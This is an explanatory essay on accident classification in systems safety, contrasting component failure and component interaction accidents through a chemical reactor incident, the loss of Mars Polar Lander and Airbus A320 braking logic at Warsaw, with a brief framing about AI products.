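# Component Failure Accidents and Component Interaction Accidents in AI Systems

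## Two kinds of accident and the test that separates them

In systems safety, the branch of engineering that deals with losses in complex systems, a *component failure accident* is a loss caused by one or more parts of a system failing to meet their requirements. A *component interaction accident* is a loss caused by the way the parts act on one another, and it can happen even when every part meets its requirements. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew the distinction in this form, working mostly from examples in aerospace and the process industries. It also applies to artificial intelligence because an AI product combines a learned model, the ordinary software around it, the people who operate it and the company that trains and runs it. When such a product does harm, somebody has to decide whether to repair a part or change the way the parts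 fit together.

A burst tank is a simple example of component failure. Suppose a tank is specified to hold a pressure of ten bar, but a weld fails at eight. The loss occurs because one part failed under conditions it should have withstood. An investigator can find the weld, and the owner can buy a better tank.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) contrasts losses like this with an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England, which Leveson had already described in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that removed the heat of the reaction. The programmers' only instruction for handling faults was that if one occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all controlled variables unchanged and sound an alarm.

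1. Catalyst went into the reactor.
2. The computer began to raise the flow of cooling water, which was still low.
3. A signal reached the computer that a gearbox was low on oil.
4. The computer sounded the alarm and held all its settings, including the low flow of cooling water.
5. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents of the reactor went into the atmosphere.

The computer met its requirements, the programmers followed their instructions, and the relief valve opened under excess pressure, as it should. The instruction to freeze the controls also looks sensible for a plant that is running steadily, where it is unwise to start changing things during an unexplained fault. It was dangerous only in the short time after the catalyst was added and before there was enough cooling. Leveson concludes that no component failed and that more reliable components would not have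 prevented the loss.

An older account of the same accident adds a fact that complicates this. According to *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (Trevor Kletz, 1981), a safety newsletter from the chemical company ICI, the operators responded to the alarm by looking for the cause of the low oil and found that the oil level was normal. The signal was false, and by the time they knew it the reactor had overheated. So something on the plant did behave incorrectly, but whether that changes the classification depends on what counts as a part, a requirement and a failure.

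### Failure, reliability and safety

A *component* is any part of a system that the analyst treats as one unit. Leveson includes electromechanical, digital, human and social parts, so a valve, a program, a learned model, an operator or a company can be a component. A *requirement* states what a component must do and under which conditions, and a component's *specification* is the set of all its requirements. A component *fails* when it does not meet its requirements under the conditions they specify.

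The last clause matters because a component can do everything it was designed to do and still not prevent an accident. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

It also follows that a component has not failed if it does something harmful because its requirements demand it. The reactor's computer met its requirements. The error was in the design of the whole plant, where someone chose one response for every fault without asking what the plant might be doing at the time.

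Leveson is wary of saying that software fails at all, and in a 2004 paper criticizes fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes) that have boxes labelled "Software Fails". Leveson's reason is that software is a design separated from any physical machine, and a design does not wear out or snap. That is a fair objection to treating programming errors as random events with a failure rate, like the wear of a bearing. But a program, or a computer running one, can still depart from its requirements. Kletz gives an example from an ICI plant, where a microprocessor was supposed to switch off all its output signals if the power failed for more than 20 seconds. Instead it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps. Kletz lists this among hardware faults, but it would equally have been a failure of the microprocessor if a programming error had caused it.

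*Reliability* is the probability that a component meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers often express it as the mean time between failures. *Safety* is the absence of unacceptable losses, and it is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but can't judge whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it sits in and what flows through it.

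High reliability is therefore not sufficient for safety. The reactor's computer was perfectly reliable in the accident that emptied the reactor. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe, as when a chemical plant makes its product on schedule for years while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Leveson explains this by distinguishing a system's mission from the constraints on how it may pursue that mission. The plant achieves its mission of making chemicals but violates the constraint that it must not poison bystanders.

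High reliability is not necessary for safety either. Engineers can design a system so that its parts fail into a harmless state. Operators who ignore the written procedure are unreliable by definition, yet some have prevented accidents this way when the procedure did not suit the circumstances. Leveson notes that employers praise operators for deviating when it works and punish them for unreliability when it does not.

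Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger tank is more reliable because it bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. A plant that shuts down at the first doubtful reading is safer than one that keeps running, but it makes less product.

Reliability still matters. A fail-safe design depends on some mechanism, even if only gravity or a spring, to bring the system to its harmless state, and that mechanism must work. Leveson also grants that reliable parts, plus a plan for when they break, did prevent accidents in fairly simple electromechanical systems. Leveson objects to assuming the same of systems with so many interactions that nobody can think through or test them all.

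### Perrow's system accident

Before Leveson, the sociologist Charles Perrow contrasted component failure accidents with what he called *system accidents*. He made the distinction in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail, so designers add alarms, buffers and spare parts. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way nobody anticipated and get past all of these safeguards. Two properties make a system prone to this. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other along paths that are hard to foresee or even to see, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. The other is tight coupling,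 meaning that there is no slack, so trouble in one place spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but its interactions are simple, and when it gives way the cause is usually a failed component. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, separates his two classes of accident by whether the designers anticipated the interaction between the failures. Leveson's criterion is whether there were failures at all. The two criteria are easy to confuse because Leveson's 2004 paper borrowed the term "system accident", credited it to Perrow, and applied it to accidents that arise from interactions rather than from failed components. Leveson's 2011 book uses the clearer term "component interaction accident". In a footnote to *Beyond Normal Accidents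 and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) say that Perrow concentrated on accidents that result from failures, but that working parts can also interact unsafely.

The gap is a little narrower than that footnote suggests, because Perrow uses "failure" more broadly, to include faulty designs and procedures. By that standard, the reactor accident involved at least two failures, a false signal and a badly conceived instruction, which interacted in a way no one expected. Perrow could call it a system accident and Leveson could call it a component interaction accident, and they would agree about what happened but disagree about whether anything had failed.

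Perrow's and Leveson's schemes classify the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island differently. More than half of a reactor core melted at the Pennsylvania plant. Perrow counts four failures, each of which would have been easy to handle alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Together they produced indications that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made matters worse. Perrow calls this a system accident because nobody had foreseen the combination. Under Leveson's definitions, the same four failures point to a component failure accident, a class that explicitly includes multiple and cascading failures. Yet Leveson also cites Three Mile Island as an accident that happened because operators followed their instructions, and operators who do that have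 not failed. The meltdown required both the equipment failures and the operators' trained response, and neither of Leveson's two terms names that combination.

The choice of scheme also affects how common each class of accident appears to be. Perrow calls system accidents rare and component failure accidents vastly more frequent. Leveson wrote in 2004 that most accidents involving software had been system accidents in the borrowed sense. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) says that many losses still come from failed components, but finds that interactions among parts working as designed are growing in number and importance. These statements can all be true, because Perrow was counting surprising combinations of failures and the later work counts losses that may involve no failure.

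### Three questions, four verdicts

A test that can be repeated from case to case has to say what to look for and in what order. Leveson's definition of failure yields one, although Leveson does not set it out in this form:

1. What are the parts?
2. What did each part have to do, and under what conditions?
3. Did any part depart from that while the conditions held?

To list a system's parts, the analyst must choose how to divide it and how finely. This choice is known as the *decomposition*, and a different one can change how the accident is classified, as an Airbus A320 accident will show. Critics have noticed the same weakness in Perrow's scheme. According to *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, an analyst can potentially define a system so that a normal accident did or did not take place. A commentary, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, adds that the interface between two parts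 can properly count as a part itself. If it does, some accidents that seemed to have no failed component do have one.

What each part had to do must be established from evidence, such as a requirements document for software, or a manual or training course for an operator. Where two parts meet, the relevant evidence is an *interface specification*, the written account of what one component may send another and what the receiver may assume about it. The conditions under which a part must do its job matter as much as the job itself, because without them the brakes of the driver who braked too late would count as failed.

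The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

| What the answers show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A part departed from its requirements, and that departure, with any further failures it set off, accounts for the loss | Component failure |
| No part departed from its requirements, and the loss came from the way the parts acted on one another | Component interaction |
| A part departed from its requirements, but the loss also needed an unsafe interaction among parts that had not failed | Mixed |
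| No requirement, or only an ambiguous one, covered the behaviour in question | Undetermined |

Almost every failure does its damage through other parts, so the difference between component failure and a mixed case depends on how those other parts behaved. Suppose one of two pumps breaks down, and the second, which was supposed to be able to carry the full load, breaks down too. That is a cascade of failures, and the accident is classed as component failure. If the remaining equipment instead works as designed, and this correct behaviour turns a small fault into a loss, the accident is a mixed case. A defect that played no part in the loss does not affect the classification, since a long enough investigation will find something broken in any large system.

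The undetermined verdict departs from Leveson, who holds that there can be no failure where there are no requirements, specified or assumed, because any behaviour is then acceptable. That definition is consistent, but it has an awkward result when used to sort accidents. If a manufacturer wrote no requirements, none of its components could ever fail, and all its accidents would count as interaction accidents by default, whatever had happened. It seems better to say that the kind of accident is not yet determined. The words "or assumed" also leave room for argument, because one engineer's assumption may be unknown to the person on the other side of the interface.

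Kletz describes an incident of this sort, in which a computer printed a long list of alarms after a power failure. The designers had assumed that the operator would immediately press a button to shut the plant down, but the operator watched the list grow and wondered what to do. If the operating instructions included shutting the plant down in this situation, the operator failed, though Kletz declines to blame anyone who has been swamped with information. If they did not include it, the designers had relied on a duty they had assumed but never written down. Kletz mentions no such instruction, so the case is undetermined.

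The test gives a mixed result for the reactor, whose parts include the oil-level sensor with its wiring, the computer, the valves, the relief valve and the operators. The computer met its requirements by holding its settings and sounding an alarm when a fault signal came in. The operators looked into the alarm, and nothing in Kletz's account suggests that their instructions required anything else. But whatever produced the oil signal reported a low level when the level was normal, which on any reasonable reading is a departure from requirements. The false signal alone would have taken the operators a few minutes to deal with. It led to a loss because the computer had been instructed to freeze its settings and catalyst had just been added. Leveson's statement that no component failed is therefore true of the computer but too strong for the plant.

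Little of Leveson's argument depends on the correction. A real shortage of oil, or any other fault signal in the same few minutes, would also have frozen the cooling water flow. The instruction applied only when something on the plant had gone wrong or seemed to have gone wrong, so it would be hard to construct a version of this accident in which every part was working properly. Oil running low through ordinary use, before its next scheduled top-up, might be one. The same three questions apply to Leveson's best-known example of an accident without any failure, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

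### Different verdicts, different repairs

The result of the test helps engineers decide where to direct their effort. The classic remedies for component failure are better parts and *redundancy*, which means duplicating a part so that a spare can take over. If two units each fail with probability *p* per call, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same call with probability *p*². For example, if each unit fails once in a thousand calls, the pair fails once in a million.

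Duplication helps only to the extent that the components are independent, and two components with the same requirements follow the same instructions. A second computer on the reactor, built to the same specification, would also have responded to the low-oil signal by holding the cooling water flow constant. Duplication protects against a machine that does not follow its instructions, but not against flawed instructions.

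Redundancy can also create new problems, because the spare parts and whatever switches between them add components and interactions. Leveson cites flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to guard against software errors. Every software problem found in those tests came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Dulac and colleagues describe the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted, and the reactor was permanently disabled.

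Perrow concluded from cases like these that if every safeguard adds complexity, systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents whatever their operators do, and society should abandon or drastically redesign the ones that could kill hundreds of people at once. Dulac and colleagues answer that this follows only if redundancy is the sole way to make a system safer, and that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways. They would rather remove the hazard, for instance by substituting a harmless material for a dangerous one, or loosen the coupling between parts, or fit interlocks that block a dangerous combination of actions. Some changes can also make a system simpler, such as using connectors that fit only one way round to prevent wiring errors. The reply is persuasive up to a point, but Dulac and colleagues concede that designers choose complex, tightly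 coupled systems because these often do more and do it more efficiently, so somebody still has to decide how much capability and efficiency to give up.

Preventing interaction accidents therefore means changing the interfaces and constraining the system as a whole. For the reactor, a suitable constraint would be that catalyst must never be in the vessel without enough cooling, whatever alarms are sounding. This constraint would have ruled out the freeze instruction at the design stage, but no single component can guarantee it, because it concerns the relation between two flows. STAMP, Leveson's wider theory of accidents, takes such constraints as its basic unit instead of failures. Kletz gave similar advice in 1981. He recommended asking what the computer will do for every possible deviation, such as too much flow, too little flow, the wrong temperature or a lost signal, and considering each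 fault separately for start-up, normal running and the later stages of a batch. The plant's hazard study could have done this, but the people who carried it out had treated the computer as a black box.

A mixed case needs both kinds of repair, but the owner may stop after the easier one. A new oil sensor would have made the reactor accident less likely to recur in the same way, but the freeze instruction would still have been in place for the next false alarm. In an undetermined case, neither repair can properly begin until someone writes down what the component has to do. Reliability is the probability of meeting requirements, so a component without requirements has no reliability to improve.

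## Mars Polar Lander and whether any part of it failed

Mars Polar Lander was a NASA spacecraft meant to spend 90 days near the Martian south pole, studying the planet's climate history. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor. On 3 December 1999 the spacecraft turned into position to enter the atmosphere. The turn pointed its antenna away from Earth, and radio contact ended as planned. Contact should have resumed after landing but never did.

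The fullest account is JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board that JPL appointed less than two weeks after the loss. The board concluded that the software had most probably switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground because it had recorded the unfolding of the legs as a landing.

### From a false signal to an engine shutdown

Each of the three legs carried a Hall Effect sensor, a magnetic switch that produces a voltage when the foot touches the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because thrust after that could tip the lander over. A signal from any one leg was enough, so that a slope or a broken sensor could not delay the shutdown. JPL reconstructs the sequence like this:

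1. About 1,500 metres up, with the lander still hanging from its parachute, the legs sprang into position. The jolt made at least one sensor signal a touchdown for a few milliseconds.
2. The software was reading every sensor once every 10 milliseconds. Two readings in a row showed a touchdown, so it set a stored value for that leg, called "Indicator State", to true.
3. The jolt died away and the sensor correctly went back to showing no touchdown. The stored value stayed true.
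4. About a minute later the radar detected a height of 40 metres. The software now checked for broken sensors by rejecting any that showed a touchdown on two successive readings. The sensor passed.
5. The software had a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, and it shut down the engines.

At that point the lander was falling at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so after a free fall of 40 metres the lander would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or roughly 22 metres per second. The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second.

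One more line of code would have prevented this. For the next lander, due to fly in 2001, engineers added an instruction that resets the stored value to false on every cycle, before the software checks the latest readings.

The false signal mattered only if it lasted long enough to be read twice. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not be read twice, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would be. For lengths in between, it depended on when the readings fell. If they fell at random relative to the jolt, a signal of *d* milliseconds had a (*d* − 10)/10 chance of being read twice, so a 12-millisecond signal would be read twice one time in five.

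Tests on a development model and on the flight legs had given average signal durations between 5 and 33 milliseconds, but the model's legs had been tested so many times that their behaviour might have changed. Engineers therefore put the 2001 lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures and deployed all three legs twice. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds the first time and 16, 12 and 25 the second. Each deployment produced one signal above 20 milliseconds, which was enough for the software to register a touchdown.

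This is strong evidence about the software but weaker evidence about the accident, because no flight data confirm the shutdown. The project's managers had decided to do without telemetry (data radioed back by the spacecraft) during the descent, because they would pay only for things that directly helped the lander to land. The board considered 33 ways the mission could have ended and rated seven plausible, including a steep landing site, a loss of control as fuel shifted between tanks, and a heatshield pierced by a tiny meteoroid. It called the premature shutdown the most probable. NASA's separate Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) said that nobody knows whether the lander got as far as firing its descent engines, but that if it did, a premature shutdown is almost certain. Any classification of the accident assumes that the lander did fire them.

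### The sentence that dropped out

Leveson uses the lander as a leading example of a component interaction accident. On this reading, the noise from the legs was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant a landing, and the software responded as its requirements specified. The legs and the software both worked, but the system's designers had overlooked how noise from the legs could affect the software.

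Others have repeated this reading and made it slightly stronger. Chen and Motet (2009), in *Modeling System Safety Requirements Using Input/Output Constraint Meta-Automata*, write that the leg system was "expected and specified" to generate the noise. The people who tested the legs certainly expected it. But one of JPL's lessons from the loss was that engineers must document the characteristics of every hardware signal that software relies on, which suggests that nobody had specified this one.

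Leveson's conclusion that the legs did not fail still seems right. JPL's electronics reviewers criticised the sensor for having no electrical filter, but the board cites no requirement that the sensor produce no signal while the legs unfolded. The system's designers had assigned the handling of stray signals to the software.

The software is a harder case because it had two sets of requirements. Systems engineers wrote requirements for touchdown sensing as a whole, and the flight software had a separate specification derived from these. The following is a shortened version of JPL's side-by-side comparison.

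| System requirement | Software requirement |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry so that the load on the processor stays constant | Check all three sensors 100 times a second during the descent, whether or not a landing event is enabled |
| Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40) | None |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and disregard any that has failed | On enabling the landing event, mark a sensor as bad if two consecutive readings show a touchdown |
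| Decide that the lander has touched down on two successive readings from one sensor | Generate the landing event on two consecutive readings from any good sensor |

The software met every requirement in the right-hand column. It checked the sensors at the proper rate, tested them when it should have, and generated a landing event from two consecutive readings of a sensor that had passed its test. The last requirement did not limit how old those readings could be, so two readings taken at an altitude of 1,500 metres would satisfy it.

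Whether the software also met the requirement in the left-hand column depends on the word "use". The systems engineers wrote that "the use of the touchdown sensor data shall not begin" until the lander was close to the ground. A programmer could argue that the software complied, since it did nothing to the engines until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres. But by then it had already judged from the data whether the lander had landed, and saved the result.

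The second meaning fits the document better. The next system requirement called for each sensor to be tested before its data was used "in the onboard logic", and setting a stored value to true is a step in that logic. The second meaning also fits the purpose of the height limit, which the board found the engineers had introduced to guard against failed sensors and possible transients (brief stray signals). The board judged that the software was supposed to ignore touchdown signals before the 40-metre point and that the programmers had not implemented this properly. On this reading, the software violated the higher requirement while meeting the lower one.

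This also explains why the two investigations seem to contradict each other. JPL writes that the flight software was required to ignore the false signals, while the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team found no software requirement to clear them. Both are correct because they refer to different documents. Leveson's accounts differ in the same way. *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* states that the flight software had to protect against a premature touchdown signal and should have ignored this one. That is hard to reconcile with her claim that the software did everything required of it, unless the two statements refer to different levels of requirements.

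Copying the missing sentence might not have saved the lander. The programmers already knew about the 40-metre point, since their code waited for it before acting, but they didn't know the reason for it. The system requirement did not mention transients either, so a programmer who had read it could still have written the same code and thought it compliant. JPL says only that the omission may have led to the flaw. The omission probably did more damage in testing, because the engineers tested the software against a list of its stated requirements and so did not test the missing rule.

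The project had several other chances to find the problem. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signals. Two weeks later the software team reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing, so no signal got through. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not deploy the legs again.

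A mistake during a test of the 2001 lander revealed the flaw. An engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down prematurely.

### Failure as a departure from what people intended

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which sets out a well-known vocabulary in computer science, would describe these events differently. It defines a system's *function* as what people intend the system to do, and the specification as a description of that function. A system fails when it does not comply with its specification, or when it complies but the specification did not adequately describe the function. In the second case, the specification itself contains a fault, either something wrong or something left out. Since each component is itself a system, the definition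 applies to the lander's software as well as to the whole lander.

Leveson also refers to a component's intended function, but she defines it by the requirements. Avižienis and colleagues treat the requirements only as fallible evidence of what people intended.

Their vocabulary also divides the path to an accident into stages. A *fault* is the cause of an *error*, which is a wrong value or condition inside the system. A *failure* occurs when the error reaches the system's output and the system delivers the wrong service. On the lander, the fault was the omission from the specification and the resulting code. It was dormant until the legs unfolded. The error was the value "true", stored for a leg that had not yet touched the ground, and it had no effect for about a minute. The software failed when it sent the command to stop the engines, which shut down as commanded.

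The scheme fits the lander well. Avižienis and colleagues note that an error may disappear before it causes a failure, for instance because something overwrites it. The extra line in the 2001 software does this overwriting a hundred times a second.

The advantage of this definition is that the software's failure no longer depends on whether somebody copied a sentence into its specification. Suppose the missing sentence had been copied, but the programmers had overlooked it and written the same code. The lander would have crashed in the same way, but under Leveson's definition the software would have failed. It seems odd that a component should count as failed in one case and not in the other when its behaviour and what people intended it to do are the same in both.

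Intentions, however, are harder to establish than requirements. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and that people may recognise one only by its consequences. After a disaster, people can easily say that nobody intended the part to do what it did. If that were enough to establish a failure, almost every component interaction accident would contain one. For example, the computer at the English chemical reactor held the flow of cooling water constant, as instructed, but one could say that it failed because its real function was to keep the reactor from overheating.

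But the two cases differ in the evidence of what the engineers intended. The lander's engineers had considered false touchdown signals, decided that the software should disregard them, and written a rule saying so. Nothing in the accounts of the reactor suggests that anybody had considered what the computer should do if an alarm came just after the catalyst was added. The intended function is a sound standard if people recorded it before the accident, but a much weaker one if an investigator has to supply it afterwards.

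### The case for Leveson's label

The best defence of Leveson's usage is practical, because people who hear that a component failed tend to look for a more reliable one. Here, as at the reactor, a second computer with the same instructions would have done the same thing. A program written by a different team from the same specification quite possibly would have too, since the same sentence would have been missing. The software would also have passed more thorough testing against the specification. The engineers did test it with a sensor that was stuck on, and it rejected the sensor and landed correctly, which gave them some confidence in the design.

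Using three sensors for redundancy made it more likely that the engines would stop after a real landing, but it also made a premature shutdown more likely, because any one sensor could trigger it. If each leg had an independent chance *p* of sending a long enough false signal, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − (1 − *p*)³. If *p* were one half, that chance would be 87.5 percent.

Leveson criticises JPL's board for recommending appropriate redundancy, fault trees, and a related method that works through the ways each part can fail. Engineers developed these techniques for hardware that wears out, and Leveson considers them not very effective against software errors. Leveson also cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors found in testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could endanger the mission came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and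 what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to everything else, and both descriptions fit the lander.

The criticism of fault trees is only partly fair. After a sister spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, was lost in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 of its senior engineers to look for ways the lander might be lost too. JPL records that their fault tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The engineers asked about it and were satisfied with Lockheed Martin's description of how the software was designed and tested. So the fault tree identified the relevant hazard before the landing, but the engineers accepted a description when they needed a test with a brief false signal.

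The word "failure" does not have to lead to the wrong repair if the report also says what kind of fault caused it. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish faults that people introduce during development from those that arise when hardware decays. An engineer who reads only that the software failed might order a second computer, but one who reads that it failed because of an omission in its specification will not.

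The immediate repair was also to a component, since the 2001 team changed a line of software and left the legs alone. Spaceflight Now reported that Thomas Young, who led the independent assessment, also attributed the defect to the software, saying that its design should have kept spurious signals from stopping the engines. But the changed line deals with only one signal on one spacecraft. Catching other such flaws requires making sure that what hardware engineers learn gets into the software requirements and then into the tests, and most of JPL's lessons from the shutdown concern this. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in the agency's register of lessons learned, draws the same conclusion.

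Leveson's label is therefore useful for showing investigators where to look. It gives less support to the claim that nothing failed, because an investigator can direct attention to the same place by stating which document the software violated and which it obeyed.

### The verdict under each definition

If the engines did shut down early, the classification depends on the standard for judging the software.

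| Standard for the software | Did the software meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Its own specification, as in Leveson's reading | Yes | Component interaction |
| The system requirements, if "use" means acting on the data | Yes | Component interaction |
| The system requirements, if "use" includes storing a conclusion from the data | No | Component failure |
| The intended function, as in Avižienis and colleagues | No, because of a fault in the specification | Component failure |

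The last two are not mixed cases, although the legs and the engines were both involved. The software was supposed to tolerate the false signal from the legs, as a tank should withstand its rated pressure, and the engines only carried out a command. If the software counts as having failed, that failure explains the loss.

The three-question test depends on what each part had to do, which the software specification defined for the lander's programmers. By that standard, which also allows the fairest comparison with other cases, the loss was a component interaction accident. This classification holds only if the parts are limited to hardware and software. Lockheed Martin's development plan also called for a review to confirm that the software requirements were correct before design began. The reviewers passed a specification that was missing a sentence. If they count as parts, a component failed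 under Leveson's definition as well.

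## The Airbus A320 and how the list of parts changes the answer

Adding the reviewers to the list of parts changed the verdict on Mars Polar Lander. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld who studies aircraft accidents, argues that such verdicts always depend on the list. His report on classifying the causes of accidents (Ladkin, 1999) describes how people arrive at the term "interaction failure". They list the parts of a system, find that none failed, and observe that the system failed anyway. A different list may include a part that did fail, and then the term no longer applies.

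Ladkin's example comes from the Airbus A320, an airliner in which computers pass the pilots' commands to the control surfaces. Two of its seven flight control computers, the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), normally move the elevators, which pitch the nose up and down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. Ladkin imagines ELAC 1 and ELAC 2 each waiting for a message from the other. Neither sends one, so both wait forever, which programmers call a *deadlock*.

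If the list has a separate entry for each of the two computers, the deadlock is an interaction failure, because neither computer has failed. Listing the pair as a single component makes the same deadlock a component failure, because that component has stopped doing its job. If the entire flight control system is one component, it has not failed, because when both ELACs stop, three other computers take over the elevators and roll the aircraft with panels on the wings.

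Two parts can each meet their specifications while the pair achieves nothing. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows this with two very small programs. One controls a number *c* and the other a number *d*, and both numbers start at 0. The first program keeps copying *d* into *c*, and the second keeps copying *c* into *d*. The first program's specification is that *c* will eventually be 1 if *d* eventually is, and the second's is the same with *c* and *d* swapped. Both programs meet their specifications, but the numbers stay at 0 for ever.

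If each program instead guarantees that its own number will stay at 0 as long as the other's does, both numbers are certain to stay at 0. This guarantee can be broken only at a particular moment, and neither program will be the first to break it. A guarantee that something will happen eventually has no particular moment at which it is broken, so each program can wait for the other indefinitely, as the ELACs do.

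### The interface as a part

Ladkin borrows a second example from Leslie Lamport. Two boxes each have an input wire and an output wire. Each box outputs a zero if it receives a zero, and otherwise outputs nothing. If each box's output is connected to the other's input, either zeros circulate forever or nothing happens. Both behaviours fit the boxes' specifications, so an engineer who knows only those specifications cannot tell which will occur.

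Ladkin uses the boxes to prove that a system contains more than the parts people usually list:

1. Suppose that the connected system consists of the two boxes and nothing else.
2. Now connect the same boxes differently, input to input and output to output. No zero can reach an input, so this system never does anything.
3. By the same reasoning, the new system also consists of the two boxes and nothing else, so it must be the same system as the first.
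4. But zeros can go round in the first system and not in the second. The two systems are different, so each must contain something besides the boxes.

Ladkin calls this extra part the interface. The proof shows that the connections matter, but it doesn't strictly require calling them a part. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words in a different order, and few people would count the order as a fourth word. Still, an analyst can reasonably treat an interface as one unit, especially if it has its own wires and rules about which side sends first.

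Ladkin also counts the specification as a part. On this view, when a subsystem fails, either its specification or one of its other parts has failed. Every system failure is then a failure of something on the list of parts, so no interaction failures are left. The deadlock becomes a failure of the interface between the ELACs, and the accident at the English chemical reactor becomes partly a failure of the instruction to freeze the controls. Avižienis and colleagues classified the loss of Mars Polar Lander as a component failure by widening the meaning of "failure", and Ladkin gets a similar result by adding to the list of parts.

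Ladkin blames a specification only when the system fulfilled it and the result was still wrong. Otherwise, as Ladkin recognizes, "the specification failed" could easily become an excuse for any accident that an analyst cannot explain. In another A320 example, Ladkin supposes that an analyst leaves the computers that control the wing panels off the list of parts, and a programming error in those computers keeps the panels down when the specification requires them to rise. The specification is not at fault, because the system did not meet it, so the analyst has to conclude that a part is missing from the list.

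That rule is workable for specifications, but an interface, like any other part, needs a requirement before it can fail. If nobody wrote down what the interface between the ELACs had to do, "the interface failed" means only that each computer worked but the two did not work together. If a document required the interface to deliver a message within a tenth of a second, the deadlock violated that requirement, and calling the interface a failed component adds information.

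### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 carrying 64 passengers and six crew from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in a storm and ran off the end of the runway. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw.

An A320 stops using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Deploying either in the air can be deadly. Ladkin cites a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that crashed in Thailand in 1991, apparently because a reverser had deployed in flight. The A320's computers therefore kept the spoilers and reversers locked until the aircraft seemed to be on the ground.

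| Device | Condition for using it |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs are compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 80 percent of a reference speed |

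The crew could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers, and they may not have had a clear picture of the conditions. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin redrew the crew manual's description of the brakes as formal diagrams, which helped expose ambiguities and gaps in the description.

The landing went as follows:

1. Pilots ahead of the Lufthansa flight reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind. As the notes in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explain, pilots who expect windshear often fly faster to have some speed in reserve. The crew added about 20 knots, the most that Lufthansa's manual allowed.
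2. The control tower reported a wind that would have been partly a headwind. The aircraft actually had a tailwind, which was 18 knots at touchdown. The limit was 10.
3. The right main wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start, at a ground speed of 170 knots (315 kilometres per hour). The pilot had banked to the right to counter a crosswind.
4. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, which did not work, and asked the other pilot for help. The crew also selected full reverse thrust, and the reversers stayed locked.
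5. Nine seconds after the first contact, the shock absorber on the left leg was compressed. The spoilers and reversers began to work, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft had already used 1,525 metres of a 2,800-metre runway.
6. It left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

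In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), Clive Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, calculated why the locks held for so long. When the nose wheel came down, the aircraft's airspeed was still 149 knots, and the wings were carrying 49.5 of its roughly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both shock absorbers took at least 12.6 tonnes. Even with the wings level, the locks would have held for about four seconds.

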